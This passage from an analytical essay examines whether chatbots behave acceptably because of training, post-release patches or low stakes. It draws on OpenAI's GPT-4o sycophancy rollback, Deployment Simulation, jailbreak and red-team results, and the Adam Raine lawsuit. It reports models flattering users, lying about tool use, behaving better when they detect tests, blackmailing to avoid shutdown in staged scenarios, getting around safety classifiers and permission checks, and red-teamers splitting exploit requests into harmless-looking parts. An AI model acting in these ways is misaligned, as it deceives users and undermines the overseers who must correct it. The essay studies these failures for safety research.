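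Hindustan Times' *Project Glasswing aims to secure the world’s software, and Anthropic’s mythology* compared the programme with GPT-2's release and suggested that scarcity partly served to justify high prices. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was OpenAI's vice president of research in 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2. Anthropic benefits from a reputation for building dangerously powerful models, but the comparison is weak. OpenAI found no strong evidence that anyone had misused GPT-2, while Mythos Preview had already found thousands of flaws that attackers could have exploited. The starting price also fell by about two-thirds between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.2, although access remained restricted.

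Restricting access to a model helps protect the public from misuse, but it is less effective for testing how the public would use the model. For example, security engineers who use a chatbot to scan code are unlikely to discover that it responds badly to a grieving teenager.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI had to decide on mixed evidence whether to release an update to GPT-4o. The update combined several changes intended to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data, including a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI later concluded that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

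Before releasing the combined update, OpenAI ran offline tests on fixed sets of questions, and the results were generally good. It also ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their ratings and usage with those of people on the old one. The users with the new version seemed to like it.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery, which OpenAI had not asked them to look for. OpenAI's researchers had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time, but its release process had no test for it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly checked whether the model would help with malicious requests. OpenAI trusted the favourable figures over a few people's impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

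The release of the GPT‑4o update began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong.

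Late on Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the worst of the behaviour. On Monday it began rolling users back to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. The repair delay was more than three days for the first fix and about five for the full rollback. This was fast for a fault that people often enjoy, but the fault had got through the final trial before release.

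OpenAI promised several changes to its process:

- It would treat problems such as deception, invented facts and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only testers' impressions and the A/B test looked good.
- It would add tests for flattery and give more weight to hands-on testing.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model and comment on it before release.
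- It would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle.

OpenAI also said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and let them choose among several personalities. Its promise to take testers' doubts into account matters most, because those doubts would have given OpenAI a reason to stop the release. A trial with volunteers is less certain to help, since volunteers may be unusually fond of the product. A choice of personalities could even let users who like flattery choose it.

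### Why approval ratings missed the flattery

An A/B test that measures how much users like a model cannot identify a fault that makes them like it more. Suppose a test compares an honest version of a chatbot with a flattering one. In one conversation out of ten, the user asks the chatbot to judge something they have done or plan to do, and users approve of 60% of the honest version's answers and 90% of the flattering version's. In all other conversations the two versions give the same answers, and users approve of 80%. The overall approval rate is 78% for the honest version and 81% for the flattering one.

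With 100,000 ratings for each version, the standard error of the difference (its typical random variation) is about 0.18 percentage points. The flattering version's three-point lead is about 17 times that, so the company can be almost certain that users prefer it. Collecting 100 times as many ratings would only measure users' approval more precisely, when the company needs to know whether the answers are good for people.

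OpenAI's A/B test was also a poor check on the training because it measured thumbs-up ratings, among other things, and the training had rewarded answers likely to get them. A model that had learned to get approval without giving better advice would do well in both.

The company could have detected the flattery by giving both versions questions from users who were clearly in the wrong and counting how often each one took the user's side. Experts could have judged the answers without knowing which version produced them. The company could also have asked users about the advice a month later. This works only if users have come to regret following the advice, but Cheng and colleagues found in experiments that people who receive flattering answers tend to become more certain that they were right.

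### Deployment Simulation

In June 2026 OpenAI described a method that uses judges other than the user and needs no users to try the new model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) calls it Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, give the details:

1. Researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying information and cut each one off after a message from the user.
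2. The new model writes the next answer. If a user had asked the old model how much baking soda to put in a recipe, the new model now answers the same question.
3. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that the company has not been tracking.
4. A grading model counts each known kind of misbehaviour, using instructions that the researchers then leave unchanged. Its share of the answers is the forecast for the new model.
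5. After release, the researchers apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecasts.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tool use. All the conversations came from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The study excluded business accounts, the API and conversations with attached files, so its forecasts are little evidence about those uses.

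#### How accurate the forecasts were

The simulation predicted the direction of changes in the real rate more accurately than OpenAI's standard test, which uses difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 cases where both methods applied and the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was right in 12 (92%) and the standard test in 7 (54%). When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the standard test in 16.

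Three of the standard test's six errors concerned extremist content. The test had found no such failures in either the old or the new model, so it predicted no change, and the researchers counted that as wrong. Without those three cases, the simulation would have been right nine times out of ten and the standard test seven. A test that produces no failures is still of little use for forecasting them, but most of the gap between the simulation's 92% and the standard test's 54% comes from this one category.

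The forecasts also had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates, measured on a logarithmic scale across 60 forecasts. The median error was a factor of 1.5. A high correlation is easier to achieve here because some faults are always far more common than others. In GPT-5.4, the real rates ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 answers, and repeating the previous model's rates would rank most of the faults correctly.

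Predicting that the previous rates would repeat was hard to improve on. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than this baseline in 11 of the 20 categories, but it did no better overall because some of its errors were large. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A company most needs to know about these large changes, but it cannot tell before release which categories they will affect.

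The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 answers.

| Failure | Previous model, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needlessly asking for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Stating facts the model had indicated were untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
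| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly. Its worst error was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted a large fall, but the rate tripled, reaching 21 times the predicted level. At 100 million answers a day, a company expecting 1,700 cases a day would get 35,200.

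Calculator hacking does little harm, but the error on emotional reliance is more worrying. This category covers answers that encourage an unhealthy dependence on the chatbot. Their rate was forecast to fall slightly, but it more than doubled. If OpenAI had relied on this forecast alone, it would have missed a failure that users may also be slow to report.

Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real service. They had GPT-5.4 answer a sample of its own real conversations in the simulation, and the rates still differed from those in actual use. They estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 with a perfect copy of the real service. They had generated the answers with different software from the real service's, and have since corrected this. Their explanation is convincing, but only forecasts for later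 models can show whether the correction works.

The researchers registered a set of GPT-5.4 forecasts before the model's release in March 2026. They then improved the simulation, registered new forecasts on 20 April, and looked at the real results the next day. The new forecasts were a fair test of the method because the researchers had not yet seen the results, but they came too late to help OpenAI decide whether to release the model.

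#### New failures, tests that models recognise, and agents

The audit for untracked misbehaviour would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it. Calculator hacking was the only new kind of misbehaviour that OpenAI knew of in the ChatGPT conversations it studied, and it was fairly common, so this result is encouraging but limited evidence that the audit works. For GPT-5.4, the researchers found no new kind of misbehaviour in real use. Their sample was large enough to detect one that occurred in about 1 in 35,000 answers, provided the audit recognised it.

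Simulated conversations are also hard for the model to distinguish from real ones. This matters because models can often detect tests and may behave better when they do. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of the real ones, 5.1% of the simulated ones and nearly all of the conventional tests as tests.

Agents are harder to simulate because they act on files and websites that change. Letting an unreleased agent use the real ones could cause the damage the company wants to predict. OpenAI therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses in simulations based on about 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions. The imitation became convincing when that model had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time and records of earlier tool responses. A model trying to pick out the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close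 to the 50% expected from guessing.

#### A version for outside researchers

Outside researchers do not have OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million chats from 2023 and 2024. Its users agreed to share their conversations in return for free access to OpenAI's models. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, had newer models rewrite the last answer in about 100,000 of these chats and compared the results with private data.

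Forecasts from public WildChat chats were off by a factor of 2.44 on average for the three GPT-5 models in the main study, compared with 1.75 for those from recent private data. An outsider could therefore roughly tell which ordinary failures are common. But the errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools. The WildChat chats are old and mostly short, with about two-thirds of those in the sample containing at most two user messages.

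Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 of the chats to compare 15 models from four companies. The ranking closely matched one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes situations. Sheahan and Carroll caution that both methods may mainly measure common faults, such as poor judgment about when to refuse. The judge was an OpenAI model and may have favoured OpenAI's models.

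#### Whether it would have caught GPT-4o's flattery

Deployment Simulation would have had a better chance than the A/B test of catching GPT-4o's flattery, because it does not depend on whether users like an answer. The new version would have written flattering replies to thousands of real requests for advice, and a grading model with suitable instructions could have counted them. But flattery itself is not one of the 20 categories, so OpenAI would have needed to add it, or the audit would have had to identify it as a new problem.

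The method also regenerates only one answer in each conversation. In early experiments, the researchers found no clear benefit from simulating several turns, but a single answer cannot show whether a user becomes angrier or more dependent after the chatbot has agreed with them for an hour.

### What staging gains and what it misses

Staging works best against common faults that people recognise quickly. In the earlier hypothetical example, a fault caused 175,000 failures in the five days before a fix reached users. If the company had first released the same model to only 1% of users and taken just as long to deliver the fix, there would have been 1,750 failures.

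A small trial usually misses rare faults. OpenAI estimates that Deployment Simulation cannot measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, so it does not solve this problem. The company still uses adversarial tests, in which people try to provoke rare and severe failures.

A chatbot version may be replaced before its slower harms appear. OpenAI updated GPT-4o roughly every ten weeks. If a model made its users lonelier over three months, OpenAI would usually have replaced it before anyone could measure the effect. Limiting each version to 1% of users for three months would help, but it would delay improvements for everyone else. A company could instead keep a small group on each version after other users move to the next one.

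Later users may also differ from the first ones. A random 1% of users represents current users fairly well, and the company can include more speakers of rarely used languages. But it cannot sample people who will start using the chatbot only because of what the new version can do. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI said that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that it had not made this use a priority in its safety work.

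Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that releasing and learning works best when a company releases often and changes little each time, but he doubted that OpenAI's models would always meet that condition. If a new model can do things its predecessor could not, old conversations and the experience of earlier users are a poorer guide to how it will fail. The early stages of its release then need to be longer, and the company has to be willing to stop at one of them. OpenAI released its GPT-4o update despite a warning from its own testers.

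## Whether correction or training explains the good record

The total harm a chatbot does depends on how many conversations it has, what share of them go wrong and how much harm the average failure does. Training and patches can both lower the share that go wrong. When the stakes are low, each failure does little harm, so a chatbot can have a good record even if it fails often. Training, patches and low stakes may each matter more or less for ordinary requests than for deliberate attacks.

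### Who holds each explanation

The first explanation is that training gives a model general dispositions, such as honesty, which carry over to situations its trainers never covered. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, comes close to this view in *Alignment is not solved*, an essay from January 2026. Several leading models of early 2025 lied or cheated on programming tests, and most would blackmail people in staged scenarios to prevent their own shutdown. Leike writes that Anthropic addressed the blackmail with some example answers, some reinforcement-learning prompts and artificial data for the scoring model. The blackmail rate has been essentially zero since Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. He concludes that simple interventions steer models very effectively.

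In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, similarly writes that more capable models have been better aligned on several measures, but that the improvement has not kept up with the rising stakes.

The second explanation is that companies fixed what customers complained about. John Wentworth gives the plainest account of how this happens, and OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment depends on such fixes. A 2025 essay on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog argues that correction should be a top priority for future systems too. It compares safeguards to the bumpers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter, and proposes that the company build many largely independent ways to notice a misaligned model and change course, even after release.

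The third explanation is that little was at stake, so the record is weak evidence about either method. The theoretical basis for this explanation is Christiano's low-stakes setting. Wentworth uses a version of the argument in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). He points out that large organisations hide problems from themselves all the time, and argues that humanity has survived this only because it is hard to wipe out the species with twentieth-century abilities.

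Evan Hubinger, who led the *Sleeper Agents* study, gives a related reason for discounting the record. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, from November 2025, he calls most current language models "pretty well aligned". But he thinks developers have met only the easy version of the problem, because people can still read what a model did and tell whether it was wrong. Leike agrees that alignment is still "on easy mode" for this reason. How easily people can check an error doesn't determine how much harm it does. A wrong drug dose may kill someone even though it is easy to check, and a slightly biased summary may do almost nothing despite being hard to check.

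### Wentworth on commercial iteration

In an online exchange about whether alignment researchers should work on RLHF, Wentworth argued that nobody needs to organise the correction of visible faults. Customers notice problems, engineers file bug reports, paid testers look for more faults, and companies have a financial reason to fix them. Many of the repairs will consist of collecting bad cases and training them away, because that is one of the few easy ways to fix a model. If a fault is easy to notice and train away, companies will fix it whether or not alignment researchers study it. Wentworth concluded that research on RLHF adds nothing to humanity's chances of surviving advanced AI.

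He thinks commercial iteration will almost certainly fail to align AGI. If he is wrong, he expects ordinary engineering to succeed without help, because he thinks a little extra iteration is very unlikely to change the outcome.

The best reply is that alignment researchers helped to develop RLHF, a method companies now use to train away faults that customers report. Christiano was the first author of the 2017 paper that introduced an early form of it, and in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* he still defends his decision to work on it from 2017 to 2020. The method therefore came partly from the kind of research Wentworth considers unnecessary. Wentworth could answer that companies needed such a method for their products and would have invented it anyway, perhaps a few years later, though there is no way to test this.

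Another participant in the exchange objected to dividing the future into cases where iteration works by itself and cases where it is hopeless. They suggested that RLHF might work only because researchers had improved it in advance, or that an early failure might lead researchers to a better technique. Wentworth replied that such middle cases are rare. He gave no evidence of how rare, and the history of chatbots includes at least one possible example, since RLHF needed years of research before companies could use it to fix problems in commercial products.

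Commercial pressure can also cause faults. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update came partly from training on users' approval, so learning from customers helped make the product worse. A comment under *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), apparently by Wentworth, states that market feedback can work only if a fair number of customers can recognise the problem. His account of automatic correction fits invented refund rules and hostile replies much better than it fits flattery.

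### New models on their first day

A newly released model has had no patches of its own, so its launch tests are some evidence of what training can do. In the September 2026 comparison in which Claude Fable 5.1 did worst without a system prompt, Anthropic also tested three older models with and without one. It used harmful requests from 16 areas of its usage policy and left out the classifiers and monitoring it applies in production. The table converts the results into failure rates.

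| Model | Failures with no system prompt | Failures with the claude.ai prompt | Share of failures that the prompt removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 60% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 91% |

With no prompt, the models gave harmless answers to about 95% to 97% of the requests. Anthropic had chosen clearly harmful requests, so failures in ordinary conversations should be much rarer. In real use of GPT-5.4, the most common of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour OpenAI tracked occurred in about 0.3% of answers. This is good evidence that training accounts for most acceptable behaviour in everyday use.

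The system prompt removed most of the remaining failures, and it is available to operators from the first day. Part of its value comes from experience with earlier models. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs. In one case, Fable 5.1 refused to name a dose for injection, then gave detailed advice on safer injection. Anthropic had seen this pattern in past releases, and the prompt greatly reduced it.

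Employees' use of Mythos 5.1 before release also gives a little evidence about agents. Anthropic's monitoring detected the model getting around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and starting other agents with permission checks switched off. These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored outputs. The figure covers only what the monitoring could recognise, and employees are not typical users.

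Launch tests also miss failures that nobody tested for. Training had made one version of GPT-4o overly flattering from the day it was released. OpenAI withdrew it within days, so it had little time to affect ChatGPT's longer record. A list of models that stayed in service makes training look more reliable than it was, because correction had already removed some of the failures.

### Open-weight models after release

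A downloaded copy of an open-weight model stays the same unless its user changes it. If later patches were the main reason chatbots behave well, these copies should behave noticeably worse than hosted chatbots.

Data on ordinary use of open-weight models are scarce because their makers receive no logs, but there is some evidence from programming. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) measured how often models write code that works but is insecure. For three Chinese developers, Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot, this became more common between the first and middle versions, then less common by the newest. On one common weakness, which lets attackers run their own code in a website visitor's browser, Moonshot's models and DeepSeek's moved in opposite directions. Open-weight models therefore have no single record in ordinary use, and a study of one family could support almost any conclusion, depending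 on the family.

The difference is clearer under deliberate attack. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) tested GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as an agent. Attackers succeeded 70.0% of the time when they gave it harmful instructions directly and 32.8% of the time when they used indirect routes. The model completed 61.7% of harmless tasks but was much easier to misuse than every closed model in the study, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2. It resisted openly malicious coding requests fairly well but often agreed to steal credentials or weaken permissions when the request looked like legitimate work.

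The study attributes the gap to better safety training in closed models. That may be right, but the comparison cannot establish it, because GPT-5.2 came out months after GPT-OSS and a hosted model may have filters that a downloaded one lacks. GPT-OSS had also benefited from some correction before release, since OpenAI had by then been running ChatGPT for more than two and a half years.

These results support the low-stakes explanation more than either of the others. Most direct attacks on GPT-OSS succeeded and OpenAI could not patch the downloaded copies, yet no known catastrophe followed. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains that OpenAI expected to have no meaningful way to intervene after release, so it gave more weight than before to how much harm the model would add to what existing technology already made possible. According to Bengio and colleagues,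 OpenAI reported that even versions it had fine-tuned for misuse stayed below its threshold for high capability. Harm was therefore limited mostly by what the model could do, and less by its refusals. Misuse on private computers can go unrecorded, however, so the lack of known disasters does not mean there was little misuse.

### One model with and without outer safeguards

Testing the same model with and without filters avoids many of these differences between models. In 2025 Anthropic sent 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The success rate was 86% without filters and 4.4% with Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers, so the classifiers stopped about 19 of every 20 attacks that got past the model's own training. The attempts did not adapt to the classifiers as a human attacker would, so the test probably overstates how well the classifiers work.

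Two versions of Anthropic's latest model allow a rougher comparison. Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 have the same weights, but Fable 5.1 has stricter safeguards. In trials on a version of the Firefox browser, Mythos 5.1 wrote a complete working attack 245 times out of 250. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs, a testing company, to try to get Fable 5.1 to write attacks on publicly documented vulnerabilities. After about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests, the testers had not gotten a complete attack from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions they succeeded with the help of a weaker model, after splitting the work into requests that looked harmless.

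The Firefox trials measured ability and the Trajectory Labs trials measured resistance on different tasks, so their results can't be combined to express the safeguards' effect as a percentage. Anthropic also wants Mythos to help defenders with this kind of work, so it has little reason to train the model itself to refuse. Most of the resistance in this case clearly comes from the safeguards, but a different kind of training might have provided some of it.

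Filters that a company installs before launch are part of the original design, not patches, but they become part of the correction loop when the company retrains them on jailbreaks found in use. A test with all filters switched off therefore measures the combined effect of the original design and the later corrections.

### Tay and Galactica

Two early systems were released with much weaker safety training. Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that imitated a teenager, on Twitter in March 2016. Users got it to post racist and pro-Hitler messages, partly by telling it to repeat what they wrote, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. Meta trained Galactica, a language model, on scientific papers and textbooks. Meta opened a public demonstration in November 2022 and closed it within three days, after users published convincing but false scientific articles that the model had written.

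Neither company found a patch good enough to keep its system running. This suggests that correction works only if the model is already reasonably well trained. If a system fails in a large share of conversations, users find new failures faster than engineers can add instructions and filters.

The systems also differed in ways other than training. Microsoft had been running a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, in China, where it had about 40 million users and no comparable scandal. Microsoft attributed Tay's failure to a coordinated attack on a weakness the company had overlooked. Galactica's main fault was inventing facts and references, but ChatGPT, which OpenAI released about two weeks after Meta closed the Galactica demonstration, did this too. Meta had presented Galactica as a tool for scientists, who quickly spotted the errors and had reason to be angry about them. Whether a company withdraws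 a system therefore depends partly on what it promised and how much embarrassment it will accept.

Comparing one model before and after training is a cleaner test of what training does. In early 2022, OpenAI compared GPT-3 with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained further with example answers and RLHF, on tasks that the models should have answered only from a supplied text. GPT-3 added made-up information 41% of the time and InstructGPT 21%. Training roughly halved this failure without any later patches, which was a large improvement but nowhere near enough for an acceptable chatbot.

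Tay and Galactica did little lasting damage, as far as anyone knows. Tay offended people and Galactica could have misled some readers, but neither could do much except produce text. Their failures are some of the best evidence that low stakes protected the public even when training was poor.

### Successive versions on the same tests

If corrections accumulate, each version of a model should do better than the last on a fixed set of tests. *JailMeter* (2026) ran 11 published jailbreak methods against four Llama models and eight GPT models, and found that attacks generally succeeded less often on newer ones. But the developers of the newer models could have trained them on the older attacks. Testing each model on attacks published after its release would help show whether training had produced a general resistance or only taught the model to resist past attacks.

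Other tests show less consistent progress. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested old and new models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios, which check whether an agent breaks rules to reach a goal. The violation rate fell in five families and rose in four. It rose by 22.8 percentage points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT, and sampling error does not plausibly explain either increase.

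*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) measured a different fault, in which a model gets the correct answer to a science question through an illegitimate shortcut. The rate fell with each new version across three GPT and three Gemini models, though these models still took shortcuts 13% to 37% of the time. Claude Opus improved from version 4.5 to 4.7 but got worse in 4.8, so a study that stopped at 4.7 would have reported steady progress in all three families.

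These setbacks are hard to reconcile with a simple version of either explanation. Newer models should not lose good dispositions if training reliably produces them, and old faults should not come back if companies keep every correction. But the tests cover agents and difficult science problems, where users may not notice a fault, so they are weaker evidence about mistakes that users complain about.

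A fixed set of attacks can also mislead. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) used an automated search to develop new attacks on each generation of Google's open-weight Gemma models. The attacks succeeded 19.0% of the time against Gemma 2, 33.7% against Gemma 3 and 12.3% against Gemma 4. The search ran three times per model, so these differences are only suggestive. Only 1.4% to 7.9% of the harmful attacks developed for one generation worked on another.

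A test that reused only old attacks could therefore have made Gemma 3 look safer than Gemma 2, even though the new attacks suggest it was more vulnerable. The low transfer rates also mean that changing a model can break an old attack without fixing the underlying fault. When a company retrains its chatbot and finds that last month's jailbreaks no longer work, it may credit its patch with a result that almost any retraining would have produced.

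### How past corrections enter new models

Training and correction are hard to separate because companies train new models on the failures of old ones. In the teaspoon example, the next model gives the right volume on its first day because engineers trained it on the correct answer. A launch test would count this as a success for training, although engineers added the answer because the old model's error had spoiled a batch of biscuits.

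Companies describe reviewing their models' behaviour on a large scale. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on difficult requests from production traffic and human testers, and reported that Astra answered more safely. Anthropic sampled users' cybersecurity work with Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 to check whether Fable 5.1's classifiers would block too many harmless tasks. Hubinger writes that current alignment training relies heavily on human iteration and review. A model that looks well trained at launch may therefore owe much of its behaviour to the years people spent reviewing bad answers.

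Developers find and fix some faults before release. According to Leike, early versions of Claude Opus 4 had record rates of deception in tests, and Anthropic mitigated most of it before release. The blackmail he describes also appeared in staged scenarios, so finding it did not depend on customer complaints. These repairs support the view that developers must find and fix individual faults, but do not show that developers must release a model to do so.

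If engineers build a test around a known failure and then train against that failure, a good score shows that the repair worked on that kind of case. A good score on a test they wrote after training is better evidence of a general disposition. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on 3 September 2026 and revised it six days later to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training. The company also added that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

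One reader of Barak's essay raised the harder objection that companies can keep training against the misbehaviour they observe, so a model will eventually look aligned whether or not it is. Leike has a partial answer. Anthropic found and removed a dataset that had made Claude Opus 4.5 more likely to recognise tests, and afterwards the model recognised tests less often and misbehaved less. If its good behaviour had been mainly a performance for testers, it should have misbehaved more. This is encouraging, but the evidence covers only one model and the kinds of misbehaviour that Anthropic knew how to measure.

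### An illustrative calculation of the shares

The following figures are invented. They give the number of failures per 100,000 requests at three stages.

| Kind of request | Before training | After training | After patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 1,000 | 10 | 1 |
| Deliberate attack | 90,000 | 50,000 | 2,000 |

For ordinary requests, training cuts failures from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, and patches then cut them to 1 in 100,000. Per 100,000 requests, that is 999 fewer failures, and training accounts for 990 of them, or 99%. For attacks, training lowers the success rate from 90% to 50%, and patches then lower it to 2%. Patches account for 48 of the 88 percentage points of reduction, or 55%. The difference is much larger in proportional terms, because patches cut the success rate by a factor of 25 and training cuts it by a factor of 1.8.

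The overall record depends on the mix of requests. With 100 million conversations, 1 in 1,000 of them an attack, a chatbot would have 1,089,000 failures before training, 59,990 after training and 2,999 after patches. Training removes about 94% of the original failures, and patches remove 95% of the rest. Attacks make up 0.1% of the traffic but two-thirds of the remaining failures. The good record could truthfully be credited to training, which prevents more than a million failures, or to patches, without which the chatbot would fail 20 times as often.

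The shares also depend on which step comes first, because the first step has more failures to remove. For ordinary requests, patches cut failures to a tenth and training cuts them to a hundredth. If the company could apply the patches first, they would reduce failures from 1,000 to 100 per 100,000, and training would then reduce them to 1. The chatbot would end up the same, but patches would account for 90% of the reduction.

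Comparing the factor by which each step cuts failures, instead of the number of failures it removes, avoids this problem only if the two steps work independently. In practice they overlap, because a filter may catch some attacks that a trained model would have refused anyway. Suppose the patches alone would cut successful attacks on the untrained model from 90% to 5%, and training would then cut them to 2%. Patches would account for 85 of the 88 points, instead of the 48 they get when training is counted first. A fair compromise is to average the two orders, which gives patches 66.5 points and training 21.5. To calculate this average for a real chatbot, a company would have to test the untrained model with the patches, as well as the three stages in the table.

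Some patches would do almost nothing for an untrained model. A base model, for example, might continue a system prompt as text instead of following it. The prompt's effect on Fable 5.1 therefore required both the prompt and the training, and cannot be attributed wholly to either.

### An experiment to separate the causes

A company could learn most by keeping an unpatched copy of its chatbot and comparing it with the patched one. It would need to do the following:

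1. On launch day, save the weights, system prompt and filters.
2. Some months later, run the same new user requests through the saved copy and the current version, and have graders judge the answers without knowing which version wrote them.
3. Assign fresh attackers at random to one version or the other, with equal time and the freedom to adapt.
4. Repeat the tests with mixed versions, such as the old weights behind the new filters, to find which repairs made the difference.

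The unpatched copy is needed partly because a chatbot's replies to the same prompt vary at random. Suppose a jailbreak works half the time, and a company collects 100 attempts that succeeded. If the company applies a useless patch and repeats those attempts, about 50 will fail. The patch will seem to have halved the attack success rate unless the company also repeats the attempts on the unpatched copy.

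A fair comparison must also give both copies the same date, because the date alone can affect the result. Chatbot operators often put today's date in the system prompt, and *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) tested the effect of changing only that date. The researchers collected 786 jailbreak prompts that had worked on Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, with the date set to 26 April 2026. Other plausible dates changed which of them succeeded. Plausible dates had no detectable effect on whether models refused safe prompts. But with the date set to 1963, a detector that reads the model's internal activity flagged 10% to 12% of harmless prompts, instead of the 1% it was set to flag.

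Measuring the effect of patching on attacks would take few trials. If an attack works 50% of the time on the unpatched copy and 2% on the patched one, 50 attempts on each should produce about 25 successes on the first and one on the second. Measuring the effect on ordinary failures would take far more trials. At the rates in the example, 100,000 requests to each copy would produce about ten failures on the unpatched copy and one on the patched copy, and a million would give a reasonably precise comparison. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) comes from a project that already separates attacks from ordinary failures on a smaller scale, by testing a system on plain prompts and then on adversarial versions of the same prompts.

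Giving real users the faulty version would expose them to failures that the company knows how to prevent. For most purposes, the company could instead replay past requests through both versions without showing users the answers, as OpenAI does in Deployment Simulation. It would still need volunteers or simulated users to study faults that build up over many messages.

None of this would remove corrections that the model inherited from its predecessors. To do that, a developer would have to fine-tune two models from the same base, one of them without any examples, scoring rules, release tests or other lessons drawn from users of earlier chatbots. If both behaved equally well on requests that neither had seen, training would explain most of the good record. This would be expensive with a leading model but feasible with a small one. The separation would still be imperfect, because the base model's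 training data includes internet accounts of Tay, Bing and many other failed chatbots.

Testing the low-stakes explanation requires data on how much harm bad answers do. A company could take a random sample of bad answers and, with the users' consent, ask what they did next. If most people ignored the answer or lost only a few minutes, low stakes would explain much of the good record, whether correction or training had kept the number of bad answers down.

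## When correcting after release stops being enough

Patching can limit the damage from a fault only under certain conditions. Suppose a fault causes f failures a day and is repaired after D days. If each failure does an average harm h, and someone can later undo or compensate for a share u of it, the lasting harm is about f × D × h × (1 − u). In Moffatt's case, u was close to 1 because the airline eventually had to pay him back.

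Faster patching reduces only D. If h is very large, one failure is too many, and the operator may first learn of the fault from that failure. A repair that takes days comes too late if the harm arrives within minutes. If u is zero, as when somebody dies, the patch helps only people who come later. D has no limit if nobody recognises the failure, as with flattery that users enjoy and do not report. Christiano's bound covers harm and delay, but it assumes that developers can tell good decisions from bad ones.

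An ordinary chatbot can meet all of these conditions when it talks to someone who is suicidal.

### Vulnerable users

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring system repeatedly flagged his messages and that the company did nothing.

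OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death and, as Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, blames use that broke its terms of service. OpenAI also says Adam told the chatbot that he had had suicidal thoughts since he was 11 and that people he had asked for help had ignored him. It says ChatGPT directed him more than 100 times to crisis services and people he trusted. The logs OpenAI cites are under seal, so outsiders cannot check either side's account against them.

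If the allegation about the flags is true, OpenAI's software detected the danger but no action followed. A faster classifier would not have helped without a rule for what to do when a user's messages kept scoring high, such as ending the conversation or alerting a person.

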